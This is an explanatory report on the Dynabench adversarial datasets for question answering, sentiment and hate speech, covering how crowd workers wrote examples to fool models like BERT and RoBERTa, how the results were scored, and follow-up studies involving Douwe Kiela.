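# The Dynabench datasets for question answering, sentiment and hate speech, and Douwe Kiela's part in them

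## How people and models produced the data, and what Kiela hoped for

AdversarialQA, DynaSent and the hate speech dataset of *Learning from the Worst* are collections of English text for training and testing language models, programs that learn from large amounts of writing and can then classify text or answer questions about it. AdversarialQA contains 36,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. DynaSent contains 121,634 sentences labeled positive, negative or neutral, and the hate speech dataset contains 41,255 short texts labeled "Hate" or "Not Hate". Much of this text comes from adversarial collection, in which people try to write examples that a live model will get wrong but other people will get right. In standard collection, people write the same kind of data without trying to fool a model.

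All three datasets became tasks on Dynabench, a web platform for adversarial data collection that Facebook AI Research opened in September 2020. Douwe Kiela, then a researcher there, led the paper that introduced the platform. He also co-wrote two of the dataset papers, *DynaSent* (2020) with Christopher Potts, Zhengxuan Wu and Atticus Geiger of Stanford University, and *Learning from the Worst* (2020) with Bertie Vidgen, Tristan Thrush and Zeerak Waseem. He did not co-write *Beat the AI*, the source of AdversarialQA, which Max Bartolo, Alastair Roberts, Johannes Welbl, Sebastian Riedel and Pontus Stenetorp, all of University College London, published in February 2020. Dynabench's organisers later adopted its data as the first round of their question answering task, and Bartolo, Riedel and Stenetorp co-wrote the Dynabench paper with Kiela.

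### Why researchers distrusted fixed benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared test on which researchers compare models. By the late 2010s, models were quickly reaching human performance on new benchmarks. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, estimated that models took about 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass it on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. Meta AI's launch announcement, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), put the figure at about one year for GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018. Yet the same models still failed on easy cases. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, cited dozens of studies showing such failures, including one in which adding a single sentence to a passage could make a question answering model answer wrongly.

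The datasets were part of the problem, because people who write test items in bulk fall into habits, and a model can learn those habits instead of the task. In one well-known dataset, the task is to judge whether a second statement follows from a first, but a model could do well without using the first. In a dataset of questions about images, the answer to "how many" questions was often "2".

*Adversarial NLI*, which Kiela co-wrote, was the direct model for Dynabench. Its task is natural language inference, which means deciding from a passage whether a statement is true, false or neither. Writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. BERT is a Google language model that learns general patterns of language by predicting hidden words, and researchers then train it further on a particular task. RoBERTa is Facebook's version, which has much the same design but was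 trained for longer on more text. Errors that other people confirmed made up 18.3% of examples in the first round and 8.6% in the third, and the average time to produce a confirmed error rose from about 200 seconds to 284.

Potts and colleagues call DynaSent "directly inspired by" the Adversarial NLI project, and Vidgen and colleagues cite it when they explain dynamic data collection. Its influence on *Beat the AI* is less direct. Bartolo and colleagues list it as one of eight earlier projects that involved a model in creating a dataset.

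### The collection loop

For sentiment, the writer picks a label, such as negative, and writes a sentence that fits it. For question answering, the writer reads a passage, writes a question and highlights the words that answer it. The target model, which the writer is trying to fool, returns its prediction almost at once. If the prediction is right, the writer changes the text and tries again, using the prediction as a clue to the model's weaknesses. Nie and colleagues allowed five attempts per passage and label in their first round and ten in later rounds.

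When the model appears to get an example wrong, the writer may be the one who is mistaken, so other people check the example. In Adversarial NLI, two people had to agree with the writer, with a third to break ties, and the researchers discarded examples that were still disputed. Once they have enough examples, the researchers divide them into training and test sets, train a new model on the enlarged training data and make it the next target. Each cycle of collection against one target model is called a round.

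One DynaSent sentence reads "This concept is really cool in name only." The target model labelled it positive, perhaps because of the words "really cool". Of the five people who then labelled it, three chose negative, one mixed and one neutral. Potts and colleagues required three votes out of five for a label, so the sentence went into the training data as a negative example. They required four votes for the test set, so it would not have qualified there.

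The three projects followed this procedure to different extents:

| Dataset | Text that people wrote against a live model | Target models | Writers | Checks by other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | All 36,000 questions | BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, with 12,000 questions each | Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | For validation and test questions, at least one of three people had to give a matching answer |
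| DynaSent | 19,975 of 121,634 sentences | One RoBERTa model | Crowd workers | Five people labelled every sentence |
| Hate speech | About 26,000 of 41,255 texts | Four RoBERTa models in succession | 20 trained annotators | One to five other annotators, with experts for disputed cases |

Only the hate speech project repeated the full cycle of data collection and retraining several times. Bartolo and colleagues trained their three target models on SQuAD, a large question answering dataset collected by standard methods, and did not retrain them between collections. They gathered a parallel set of questions against each model. One of the three, BiDAF, is an older and weaker design than the other two. The rest of DynaSent consists of sentences from Yelp reviews, many of which the researchers picked because an earlier model had probably misclassified them.

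The remaining 15,000 or so hate speech texts are perturbations, which are minimal edits to a text meant to reverse its correct label, such as replacing the name of an ethnic group in a hostile sentence with "the local council". Annotators wrote these edits without seeing the model's predictions.

### How to read the scores

The model error rate is the share of submitted examples that the target model gets wrong. The validated rate counts only errors that other people have confirmed. A falling rate suggests a better model only if the writers and their material stay the same, and in practice writers get better at fooling the model. Kiela and colleagues reported validated rates of 33.2% for inference, 33.7% for question answering, 35.0% for sentiment and 43.9% for hate speech, and warned that the tasks are not necessarily comparable. Even figures for a single task can mislead. For inference,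 Adversarial NLI reported 9.5% over three rounds, against 33.2% in the Dynabench paper. The fourth round had by then added only about a thousand examples, too few to explain the gap, so the two papers must compute the rate differently.

Question answering has two standard scores, both out of 100. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. If P is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the reference is "New York" and the model answers "New York City", the exact match score is 0, but P is 2/3 and R is 1, so F1 is 0.8, or 80 out of 100. Bartolo and colleagues also used F1 while writers were trying to fool the model. They counted any answer that scored above 40 as a win for the model, so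 that writers could not succeed through a trivial difference in wording.

Sentiment and hate speech detection are classification tasks, usually scored by macro F1. For each class, precision is the share of texts assigned to it that belong there, and recall is the share of texts belonging there that are assigned to it. Researchers combine the two into an F1 score for each class, then average those scores so that each class counts equally. This matters when one class is rare. If 90% of the texts in a test set are harmless, a classifier that labels every text "Not Hate" is 90% accurate, but its macro F1 is only about 47 out of 100.

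Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy on data that differ from its training data, so a claim of robustness needs to specify which data. A model may become robust to new questions from the same kind of adversarial writer without improving on questions that people type into a search engine. For hate speech, the main outside test is HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2020. It has 3,728 short test cases in 29 categories, each of which tests for a known weakness of hate speech classifiers. As Vidgen and colleagues point out, a good result shows that a classifier lacks those particular weaknesses but does not establish that it is strong in general.

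### Testing models and training them

Adversarial data have two uses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

These tests measure how well a model handles examples that fooled a target model. The target model's own score means little, because the researchers kept only its mistakes. The BERT model targeted in the first round of Adversarial NLI scored zero on that round's test set, while a RoBERTa model with the same training data scored 47.6%. Guessing would give 33%. In the later rounds, with RoBERTa as the target, both kinds of model scored below chance, which suggests that the writers had found weaknesses common to both.

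Kiela and colleagues wrote that their main motive was to measure progress. They considered a live model "obviously useful for evaluation" but were less sure that the resulting adversarial data help training in general. Nie and colleagues had seen better results after replacing some standard training data with an equal amount of adversarial data, especially with small training sets. But Kiela and colleagues cited a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues in which training examples rewritten to reverse their labels did not necessarily improve performance on other data.

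### The case for Dynabench, and its authors' own doubts

Kiela and his co-authors argued that an ordinary test measures the average case, which is "much less interesting" than the worst. A system in a critical setting has to cope with the awkward inputs that people will give it. The launch announcement compared a fixed benchmark to a written exam, for which a student can memorise facts, and Dynabench to an oral exam with unexpected questions. The examples that writers find in a few minutes are not strictly the worst case, but they are still a harder test than a random sample.

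The larger hope rested on repeating the process. When writers find a weakness, the next model trains on it, and writers have to look for another. As long as researchers keep using the earlier rounds, the paper argues, "any model biases will be fixed in the limit". The paper did not demonstrate this. Writers would have to keep finding the remaining weaknesses, and each new model would have to retain what its predecessors learned. At the time, none of the four tasks had gone beyond a fourth round. The launch announcement went further, saying that the process "cannot saturate".

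The paper discusses what could go wrong more openly than the announcement does. It answers the question of whether the method would produce unnatural text with "Yes, that is a real risk", because crowd workers are not typical of the population and writing to defeat a machine is not ordinary communication. *Beat the AI* had already found that training on adversarial questions alone hurt performance on ordinary ones, while training on both kinds together did not. Writers might also fixate on one weakness and let others return, so the paper recommends testing on every past round as well as on good fixed test sets.

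The data might also depend too heavily on the particular target model, so Kiela and colleagues suggested using several models of different designs at once. They conceded that nobody can put future models in the loop, and assumed instead that current models are good enough to stand in for them. The usefulness of these datasets over time depends largely on that assumption, which they acknowledged they could not guarantee.

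Another concern was cost. An example cost about $0.50 to obtain and validate in SNLI and $0.64 in MultiNLI, two inference datasets collected in the standard way, compared with roughly $1.00 in Adversarial NLI. The price tends to rise as models improve, because more attempts to fool them fail. Kiela and colleagues called it a "research bet" that each example would be worth the extra money. They advised mixing adversarial data with ordinary data in training and testing on both.

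### Dynabench and Kiela since 2021

Facebook no longer runs the platform. A notice in the original code repository, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, directs users to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for benchmarks of computer hardware. When MLCommons announced its Dynabench working group, it reported more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 contributed examples. In March 2023 the platform also hosted the leaderboards of DataPerf, a set of competitions about dataset quality, according to Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*. Adversarial data collection is still one of the stated aims of the consortium's working group on data, which MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* describes as powered by Dynabench.

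Kiela had grown more confident about the method by 2022. In his slides for the talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela (2022) asked why anyone would still use traditional collection if adversarial collection yields better training and test data faster. He left open how unnatural adversarial data are and how much that matters. He also set evaluation the broader goal of finding out whether a system can work successfully with people on its intended task, in line with their expectations and in their best interest.

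His later work on evaluation pursues that goal differently. In *LMUnit*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2025), including Kiela and Vidgen, break the quality of a model's response into explicit criteria that work like small tests in ordinary language, and train a separate model to score responses against them. They describe human evaluation as "costly and noisy" and existing automatic scores as too coarse. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Kiela was joining Google DeepMind from Contextual AI, the company he had co-founded and led (*Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal*, 2026).

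## Question answering: what training on AdversarialQA improves

Training on adversarial questions makes a model better at answering other adversarial questions. It is much less clear whether this training helps with questions people ask when they aren't trying to fool a model. In a randomised trial that Kiela co-authored, ordinary questions were usually better training data for that purpose.

### Three sets of questions

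Bartolo and colleagues split each of their three sets of 12,000 questions into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The sets use the same Wikipedia passages as SQuAD. Writers fooled BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. The researchers did not retrain the models between collections, so the falling success rate reflects differences between the models.

Stronger target models led to harder questions. The passage gave the answer in almost the same words as the question for 57% of a sample of SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of the questions people wrote against BiDAF. Questions written against BERT and RoBERTa more often required outside knowledge or combining several facts.

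People also found the questions written against stronger models harder. When Bartolo and colleagues compared a second person's answers with the writer's, the F1 score was 78.5 on the BiDAF set, 76.9 on the BERT set and 73.7 on the RoBERTa set. These scores measure agreement between two non-experts, and Bartolo and colleagues had already removed questions on which none of three checkers matched the writer. The scores are a useful reference point, but a careful reader could score higher.

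### Gains on adversarial questions, losses on ordinary ones

To see what the questions were worth as training data, Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies of each model on different sets. These are the F1 scores for RoBERTa:

| Training data | SQuAD test | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF set | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
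| BERT set | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| All of SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| All of SQuAD and the RoBERTa set | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| All of SQuAD and all three sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| Non-expert humans | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Training on any of the adversarial sets nearly doubled RoBERTa's score on the RoBERTa set. The BiDAF set was almost as useful as the RoBERTa set (39.9 against 41.0), although BiDAF is a much weaker model. This suggests that adversarial questions remain useful for training after the model they were written to fool is out of date.

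Training on AdversarialQA also lowered scores on ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 82.8 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, but 72.1 after training on the RoBERTa set. The drop was much smaller with the BiDAF set, probably because questions that a weak model gets wrong are more like ordinary ones. Adding the full SQuAD training data, about 87,600 questions, removed the drop and kept the gains. Even with all the data combined, RoBERTa remained 21 points below the human score on the RoBERTa set.

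Not every model could learn from these questions. After training on the BiDAF set, the BiDAF model scored only 11.6 on that set's test questions, compared with 15.7 after training on SQuAD. Its score on SQuAD fell from 54.3 to 20.9.

Bartolo and colleagues also tested on two outside datasets. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, RoBERTa scored 62.8 after training on SQuAD, 66.9 after training on the BiDAF set and 61.6 after training on the RoBERTa set. The gain on DROP, a dataset that requires counting and comparison, was much larger, from 39.4 to 55.4 with the BiDAF set. But DROP's question writers had also been trying to beat a BiDAF model, so it is not an independent test of ordinary questions.

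### Questions that fool only one copy of a model

A question entered AdversarialQA because one trained copy of a model got it wrong. To find out how much the choice of copy mattered, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each target model ten times on the same SQuAD data. They changed only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the training examples.

The original BERT had, by design, an exact match score of 0 on the BERT set. The retrained copies averaged 19.7 on the validation questions and 18.9 on the test questions. The test figure was 16.1 for RoBERTa and 11.6 for BiDAF. So nearly a fifth of the questions in the BERT set were included because of chance variation in one training run. Most of the difficulty persisted after retraining, since the new copies still failed to match the reference answer on about four questions in five.

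The check also provides a fair baseline for measuring improvement. The original RoBERTa had an F1 score of 5.9 on the RoBERTa test questions, and retraining alone raised it to 26.7. Adding the RoBERTa set to the training data raised it to 45.9, so the adversarial questions account for about 19 points of the 40-point improvement.

### A randomised trial

The results of the comparison with SQuAD might reflect who the question writers were and how the researchers recruited and instructed them, because different people wrote the SQuAD questions several years earlier. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed that problem by randomly assigning writers to a data collection method.

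The 741 question writers worked in three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a later model of a similar kind), and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. The base pay was the same, but writers in the adversarial groups earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled the model. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

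Writers in this trial could also submit questions that the model answered correctly, so the researchers could separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. If two of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into one training set, two random questions from the same adversarial group went into another, and two random questions from the standard group went into a third. Each set had about 11,300 questions, and all three had the same number on any given passage. The researchers built three sets for ELECTRA in the same way.

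They then trained several models on each set and tested them on AdversarialQA and on 12 other question answering datasets. These are some of the exact match scores for RoBERTa with the three sets from the BERT comparison:

| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random adversarial questions | Standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, RoBERTa set | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| AdversarialQA, BiDAF set | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
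| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Natural Questions | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

At least for RoBERTa, the trial confirmed the main finding of *Beat the AI*, that training on adversarial data helps models answer adversarial questions. The advantage was less consistent for other models. When BERT was trained on questions that had fooled it, it scored slightly higher on the RoBERTa set than when trained on standard questions (11.0 against 9.1), but lower on the BiDAF set (25.1 against 30.1).

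On most other datasets, training on standard questions gave better results. BERT scored significantly higher with them on 9 of the 12, and by more than ten points on 6 of those. On BioASQ, BERT scored 35.1 after training on standard questions and 23.5 after training on questions that had fooled it.

DROP was the main exception. RoBERTa gained about ten points on it from training on the questions that fooled BERT, though BERT did not benefit in the same way. DROP is itself adversarial, and it also tests reasoning with numbers, which the question writers who faced BERT seem to have noticed that BERT did badly. In samples of 100 questions, 18 of the random adversarial questions and 11 of those that fooled BERT required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the standard questions. RoBERTa may simply have had more practice at this kind of reasoning.

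Models usually performed better when trained on a random sample of the adversarial questions than when trained on only those that had fooled the target model. This is probably because selecting only the successes removes many ordinary questions, such as those about dates, which BERT was apparently good at answering. In validation sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial questions and 50 of those that fooled BERT. Bartolo and colleagues kept only questions that defeated the target model, so they may have discarded useful training data.

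In the same trial, Kaushik and colleagues tested the Dynabench paper's advice to mix adversarial data with ordinary data. They added the questions that fooled BERT to 23,100 examples from Natural Questions. RoBERTa's score on held-out Natural Questions examples barely changed, from 73.5 to 72.6, but its score on TriviaQA fell from 47.5 to 38.8. Adding standard questions instead left the TriviaQA score at 48.0. Mixing preserved performance on the kind of question found in the ordinary data, but not on other kinds. Adding SQuAD had similarly preserved the SQuAD score in *Beat the AI*.

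### Twenty rounds instead of one

The trial covered a single round of collection, but Kiela's larger hope for the method depended on repeating it. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), again including Kiela, suggested in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that many rounds might overcome the problem Kaushik and colleagues had found.

Many rounds on a full-sized dataset would have taken years, so the researchers shrank the task. They used language inference with only two labels, for whether or not a statement follows from a passage, and just ten passages from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books. Three groups of crowd workers each wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds. One group wrote without a model, another wrote against a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout, and the third wrote against a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained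 after each round, which took about a day.

For the final test, three of the authors and five other researchers wrote about a thousand statements on the same ten passages, without trying to fool a model. Models trained on standard data did better for the first four rounds, but that advantage then disappeared. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained-model group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. The first model's accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the second, while people scored 93.2%. Data from the group whose model was never retrained also beat standard data by the end, but by less, so retraining explains only part of the benefit. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one, but Wallace and colleagues judged adversarial examples better value because fewer were needed for the same accuracy.

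Statements from the retrained-model group were also longer, more varied and grammatically more complex than those from the other two groups. A model given only the statement, without the passage, predicted the correct label 75.4% of the time on the standard data and 69.7% on data from the retrained-model group. This supports the argument that the process makes shortcuts less common, although 69.7% is still above the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

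The result is a very limited answer to the trial because it rests on only ten passages. By the end, the models had trained on roughly 700 statements about each passage, while the trial had about three questions per passage. The test used the same ten passages, so it measured how thoroughly a model had learned to reason about them, not whether its skill carried over to new texts. Wallace and colleagues also tried two inference tests based on other texts, HANS and MNLI, and the models from all three groups did about as well as the starting model had before the new training.

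The change of task also matters, since choosing between two labels differs from finding an answer in a passage. Wallace and colleagues called it "vital" to repeat the experiment on question answering and sentiment. Their result is compatible with the trial's, because many rounds of adversarial writing may cover a narrow body of material better than standard writing does without making a model more reliable elsewhere.

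### Synthetic questions

To get more adversarial questions more cheaply, Bartolo, Kiela and colleagues trained a text generator on SQuAD and AdversarialQA and had it write new ones. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), they describe using six question answering models to correct or discard bad questions, then training RoBERTa on 314,811 of the synthetic questions before training it on the human-written data. Crowd workers randomly assigned to different models fooled this version 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for a version trained without synthetic questions. Scores also rose on 9 of the 12 datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used. But the human test did not include a model trained on the same number of ordinary synthetic questions, so it is unclear from that test how much of the improvement came from the questions being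 adversarial.

### AdversarialQA in 2025 and 2026

With the synthetic questions, RoBERTa reached an F1 score of 76.0 on the BiDAF set, 2.5 points below the non-expert human score. On the RoBERTa set it reached 58.0, 15.7 points below the human score for that set. Bartolo and colleagues had warned in 2020 that sets built against weaker models might become outdated, and the BiDAF set was nearly outdated a year later.

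In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used AdversarialQA to test how well 13 open language models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, handle edited passages. They replaced passages with later versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only those that still contained the answer to at least one question. The share of responses that included a correct answer fell by an average of 11.0% on the BiDAF set, 12.7% on the BERT set and 11.1% on the RoBERTa set, relative to the share with the original passages. It fell by 4.7% on HotpotQA, another Wikipedia dataset, and 22.2% on DROP.

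These results show that small language models can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong after an editor rewrites the passage. They do not show how many AdversarialQA questions the models can answer, and they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The models may also have seen the datasets during training, as Wu and colleagues acknowledged. *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2026), the version of the study published in July 2026, used six datasets and no longer included AdversarialQA.

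Exact match and F1 are also poorly suited to current models, which often give a correct answer in different words from the reference. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human judgements on four similar datasets, including DROP. The correlation was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for F1, but up to 0.85 when another language model judged the answers. On DROP, Llama 3.1 70B had an exact match score of 34.2, while the judge that agreed best with people gave it 83.3, partly because the model would write "93.5%" where the reference answer was "93.5". A large language model's low exact match score on AdversarialQA could therefore be due more to its wording than to poor reading comprehension, and would not be comparable with RoBERTa's scores from 2020.

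## Sentiment: DynaSent and tests chosen to defeat one model

DynaSent provides less evidence about adversarial collection than its place on Dynabench suggests. About five-sixths of its sentences come from ordinary Yelp reviews, and it reports the effect of training only for those sentences. But its results do show how much a test can distort a comparison between models when the examples are chosen to defeat one of them.

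### Round 1: searching Yelp for likely errors

Potts and colleagues began with Model 0, a RoBERTa classifier they trained on about 3.8 million labelled texts from five existing collections. Most were Amazon and Yelp reviews labelled by star rating, with one or two stars counted as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive. Model 0 performed well on positive and negative reviews but much worse on neutral ones. On Yelp, its F1 scores were 90.5 for positive, 89.1 for negative and 59.4 for neutral.

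The researchers took the sentences for Round 1 from a collection of eight million Yelp reviews. They chose half of them because Model 0 had labelled a sentence from a one-star review positive or a sentence from a five-star review negative. These predictions were not necessarily wrong, since a one-star review can still praise the parking. Five crowd workers therefore labelled every sentence in the round as positive, negative, mixed or neutral, meaning without sentiment. For 47% of the sentences, the majority chose positive, negative or neutral and Model 0 had predicted something else. For example, it labelled "Probably a little pricey for lunch" neutral, while four of the five workers chose negative.

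Round 1 contains 101,659 sentences, including 3,600 for validation and 3,600 for testing. The test set has 1,200 sentences for each of the three labels. The researchers chose these sentences so that Model 0 would get a macro F1 of 33.3, the score expected from random guessing.

### Round 2: editing real sentences

The researchers then trained a new classifier, Model 1, on Round 1 and the older collections, and put it on Dynabench, where workers had ten attempts to fool it. Workers earned 30 cents per task and another 30 cents if other people confirmed that the model was wrong.

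In a pilot, some workers wrote sentences from scratch, while others saw a sentence from a Yelp review and could edit it. The instructions showed how "The team did a great job" could become "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted." Workers who wrote from scratch produced dozens of sentences that attributed an opinion to other people and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". A model can learn that pattern without getting better at judging sentiment.

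Sentences based on a prompt were longer and had a more varied vocabulary, closer in both respects to the Yelp sentences of Round 1. Some workers changed only a few words of the prompt, while others kept little of it. Potts and colleagues dropped the version without prompts and kept its sentences out of the validation and test sets. Their case for prompts rests on how natural and varied the text is. They did not train a model on each kind of sentence, so they did not show that prompted sentences are better training data.

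Round 2 added 19,975 sentences, and workers fooled Model 1 about 19% of the time. The researchers said the rate was low because the model was hard to fool, some workers misunderstood the goal, and many wrote sentences with mixed sentiment, a label that Model 1 could not predict. The paper by Kiela and colleagues reports a validated rate of 35% for the same number of examples, and neither paper explains the difference.

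### What changed after training on Round 1

These are the macro F1 scores of the two models on the test sets. SST-3 is a three-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

| Test | Model 0 | Model 1 | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 33.3 | 81.4 | 88.0 |
| Round 2 | 56.8 | 33.3 | 90.0 |
| Yelp | 79.7 | 73.1 | – |
| Amazon | 76.6 | 72.5 | – |
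| SST-3 | 72.2 | 72.7 | – |

The human estimate is the average score of the five workers' labels compared with the majority label. Potts and colleagues call it conservative, and 614 of the 1,280 workers in Round 1 never disagreed with the majority. But the researchers had kept only test sentences on which at least four of the five workers agreed, so the workers' average accuracy could not fall below 80%.

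Model 1 came within seven points of that estimate on Round 1 but lost 6.6 points on Yelp and 4.1 on Amazon. Some of the loss may come from cuts the researchers made to the older training data when they added Round 1. To stop the older reviews from dominating, they reduced the Yelp training set from 650,000 reviews to 90,000 and the Amazon set from 3 million to 400,000. They also removed all two-star and four-star reviews from the training data, though not from the tests.

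The main text of the DynaSent paper doesn't report on any model trained on Round 2, the sentences people wrote on Dynabench, so it offers no evidence that training on them makes a model more robust.

Mohanty, Goyal and Dotterweich (2021), in *Emotions are Subtle*, trained models on both rounds. Their best scores were 81.4 on the Round 1 test and 70.5 on the Round 2 test. Because they did not train a model without Round 2, it is unclear how much the Round 2 sentences contributed. The models also did poorly on other data, with best scores of 63.3 on SST-3 and 52.5 on Amazon. Unlike Model 1, the models were trained only on DynaSent, and the researchers cut off test reviews at 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Allowing 256 tokens raised accuracy on Yelp by about six points.

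### The meaning of "neutral"

Potts and colleagues attributed the losses largely to a change in what "neutral" means. A three-star review may express no opinion, or it may mix praise with complaint. In DynaSent, neutral sentences convey no sentiment, and mixed ones have a separate label.

To test this explanation, they had their own workers relabel the 1,100 validation sentences of SST-3. Of the 444 positive sentences, 367 stayed positive, and 359 of the 428 negative sentences stayed negative. Only 44 of the 228 neutral sentences stayed neutral. Workers judged 64 of the others positive, 57 negative and 39 mixed, and reached no majority on 25. (The five counts for neutral sentences add up to 229, so one of the paper's figures is off by one.) Workers therefore judged more than half of the neutral sentences positive or negative. All five labelled "Barely gets off the ground" negative, for instance.

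A second experiment supports the same explanation. The researchers trained Model 0 further on larger and larger samples of Round 1. Its F1 score for neutral sentences rose steadily on Round 1 and fell sharply on the older datasets, while its scores for positive and negative sentences fell only slightly. The comparison between Model 0 and Model 1 shows a different pattern. On Yelp, Model 1 lost 7.4 points on positive reviews and 9.5 on negative ones, but only 2.8 on neutral ones, and on Amazon its neutral score rose. A new definition of "neutral" could still explain these losses if Model 1 labels mildly positive reviews neutral, but so could the missing two-star and four-star reviews.

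A classifier that labels "Barely gets off the ground" negative is right by DynaSent's definition and wrong by SST-3's, so its score on SST-3 can fall without any loss of skill. Part of Model 1's gain on Round 1 may also come from learning a definition that Model 0 was not trained on. Neither the gain nor the losses therefore directly measure a change in robustness.

In the *DynaSent datasheet* (2020), Potts, Wu and colleagues urged "extreme caution" about assuming that models trained on these reviews would work on other kinds of text, such as medical notes or assessments of job performance.

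### Why the older model wins on Round 2

Model 0 scores 23.5 points higher than its successor, Model 1, on the Round 2 test. The researchers chose the 720 test sentences so that Model 1 would score 33.3, and did not select against Model 0.

Suppose that models A and B label the same 100 sentences and each gets 20 wrong, with 10 of those mistakes shared. The models are equally accurate, but they would score differently on a test made of the 20 sentences A got wrong and 10 picked at random from those it got right. A would get 10 of the 30 right, or 33%. B would get 10 of the first 20 right and probably about nine of the other 10, or about 63% overall. A test built the same way from B's mistakes would reverse the result.

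The bias was even stronger in Round 2, because workers had revised their sentences in response to Model 1's predictions. Model 0's score of 56.8 suggests that many of the sentences are hard for both models, since Model 0 scored between 72 and 80 on the three older tests. The score does not show that Model 0 is the better classifier.

The way the Round 1 test examples were selected also exaggerates Model 1's improvement on them. The test was built to put Model 0 at chance, so almost any other competent model would have scored higher, even without training on Round 1. With AdversarialQA, retraining BERT with a new random seed was enough to raise its score on the questions that had fooled it. Potts and colleagues reported no comparable result for Model 0, so it is unclear how much of the 48-point rise came from the new training data.

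### Whether such tests can rank models fairly

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with 18 models. Most of their experiments used filtering, in which a model removes the easy examples from an existing test and nobody writes new ones. Round 1 of DynaSent is similar, because Model 0 helped pick existing sentences.

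In their method, a language model first turns each example into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers then train on random samples of those lists. If enough of them label a test example correctly, it counts as easy and the method removes it. The method repeats these steps until it finds few easy examples. The researchers applied it to four datasets, two for language inference and two for commonsense reasoning, and used each of the 18 models in turn as the filter.

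Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for nearly every model, but it also reordered the rankings. On MNLI, an inference dataset with three labels, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The scores were then so close together, and so near chance, that a few examples could move a model several places. A model also tended to drop several places, and never rose, when the filter was built on the same pretrained model.

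Stronger filters also left more examples on which human labellers had disagreed. DynaSent's test sets partly avoid this problem because at least four of five workers had to agree on each sentence's label.

There is less evidence on tests that people wrote. Phang and colleagues trained models on standard data and tested them on AdversarialQA and Adversarial NLI. On AdversarialQA, questions written against stronger target models were generally harder for every model, and better models still tended to score higher. The questions seemed somewhat harder for the target models than for the others. This difference was clearer in the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI, where RoBERTa, the target, scored well below chance while most other models scored about at chance. Only two of the target models, BERT and RoBERTa, were among the 18 models tested, and the researchers said they could not draw strong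 conclusions. They advised testing a wide range of models and not using the target model's score to measure how hard a test is.

Kiela and colleagues had proposed using several target models with different designs and random seeds. The fourth round of Dynabench's inference task used two designs, but DynaSent's Round 2 had only one target. Phang and colleagues thought that combining models could also make filtering fairer, but that it would take far more resources and would not solve the problem of disputed labels. A group of target models would spread the disadvantage among its members, though the test could still favor a model unlike any of them.

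### Scores since 2020 and the missing version 2

Beno (2025), in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, tested newer models on each round separately. The fine-tuned models had extra training on 102,097 sentences from DynaSent and SST-3, of which only 13,065 came from Round 2. These are their macro F1 scores:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | SST-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA Large, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 77.3 | 71.8 |
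| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 81.0 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 89.7 | 87.0 | 75.8 |
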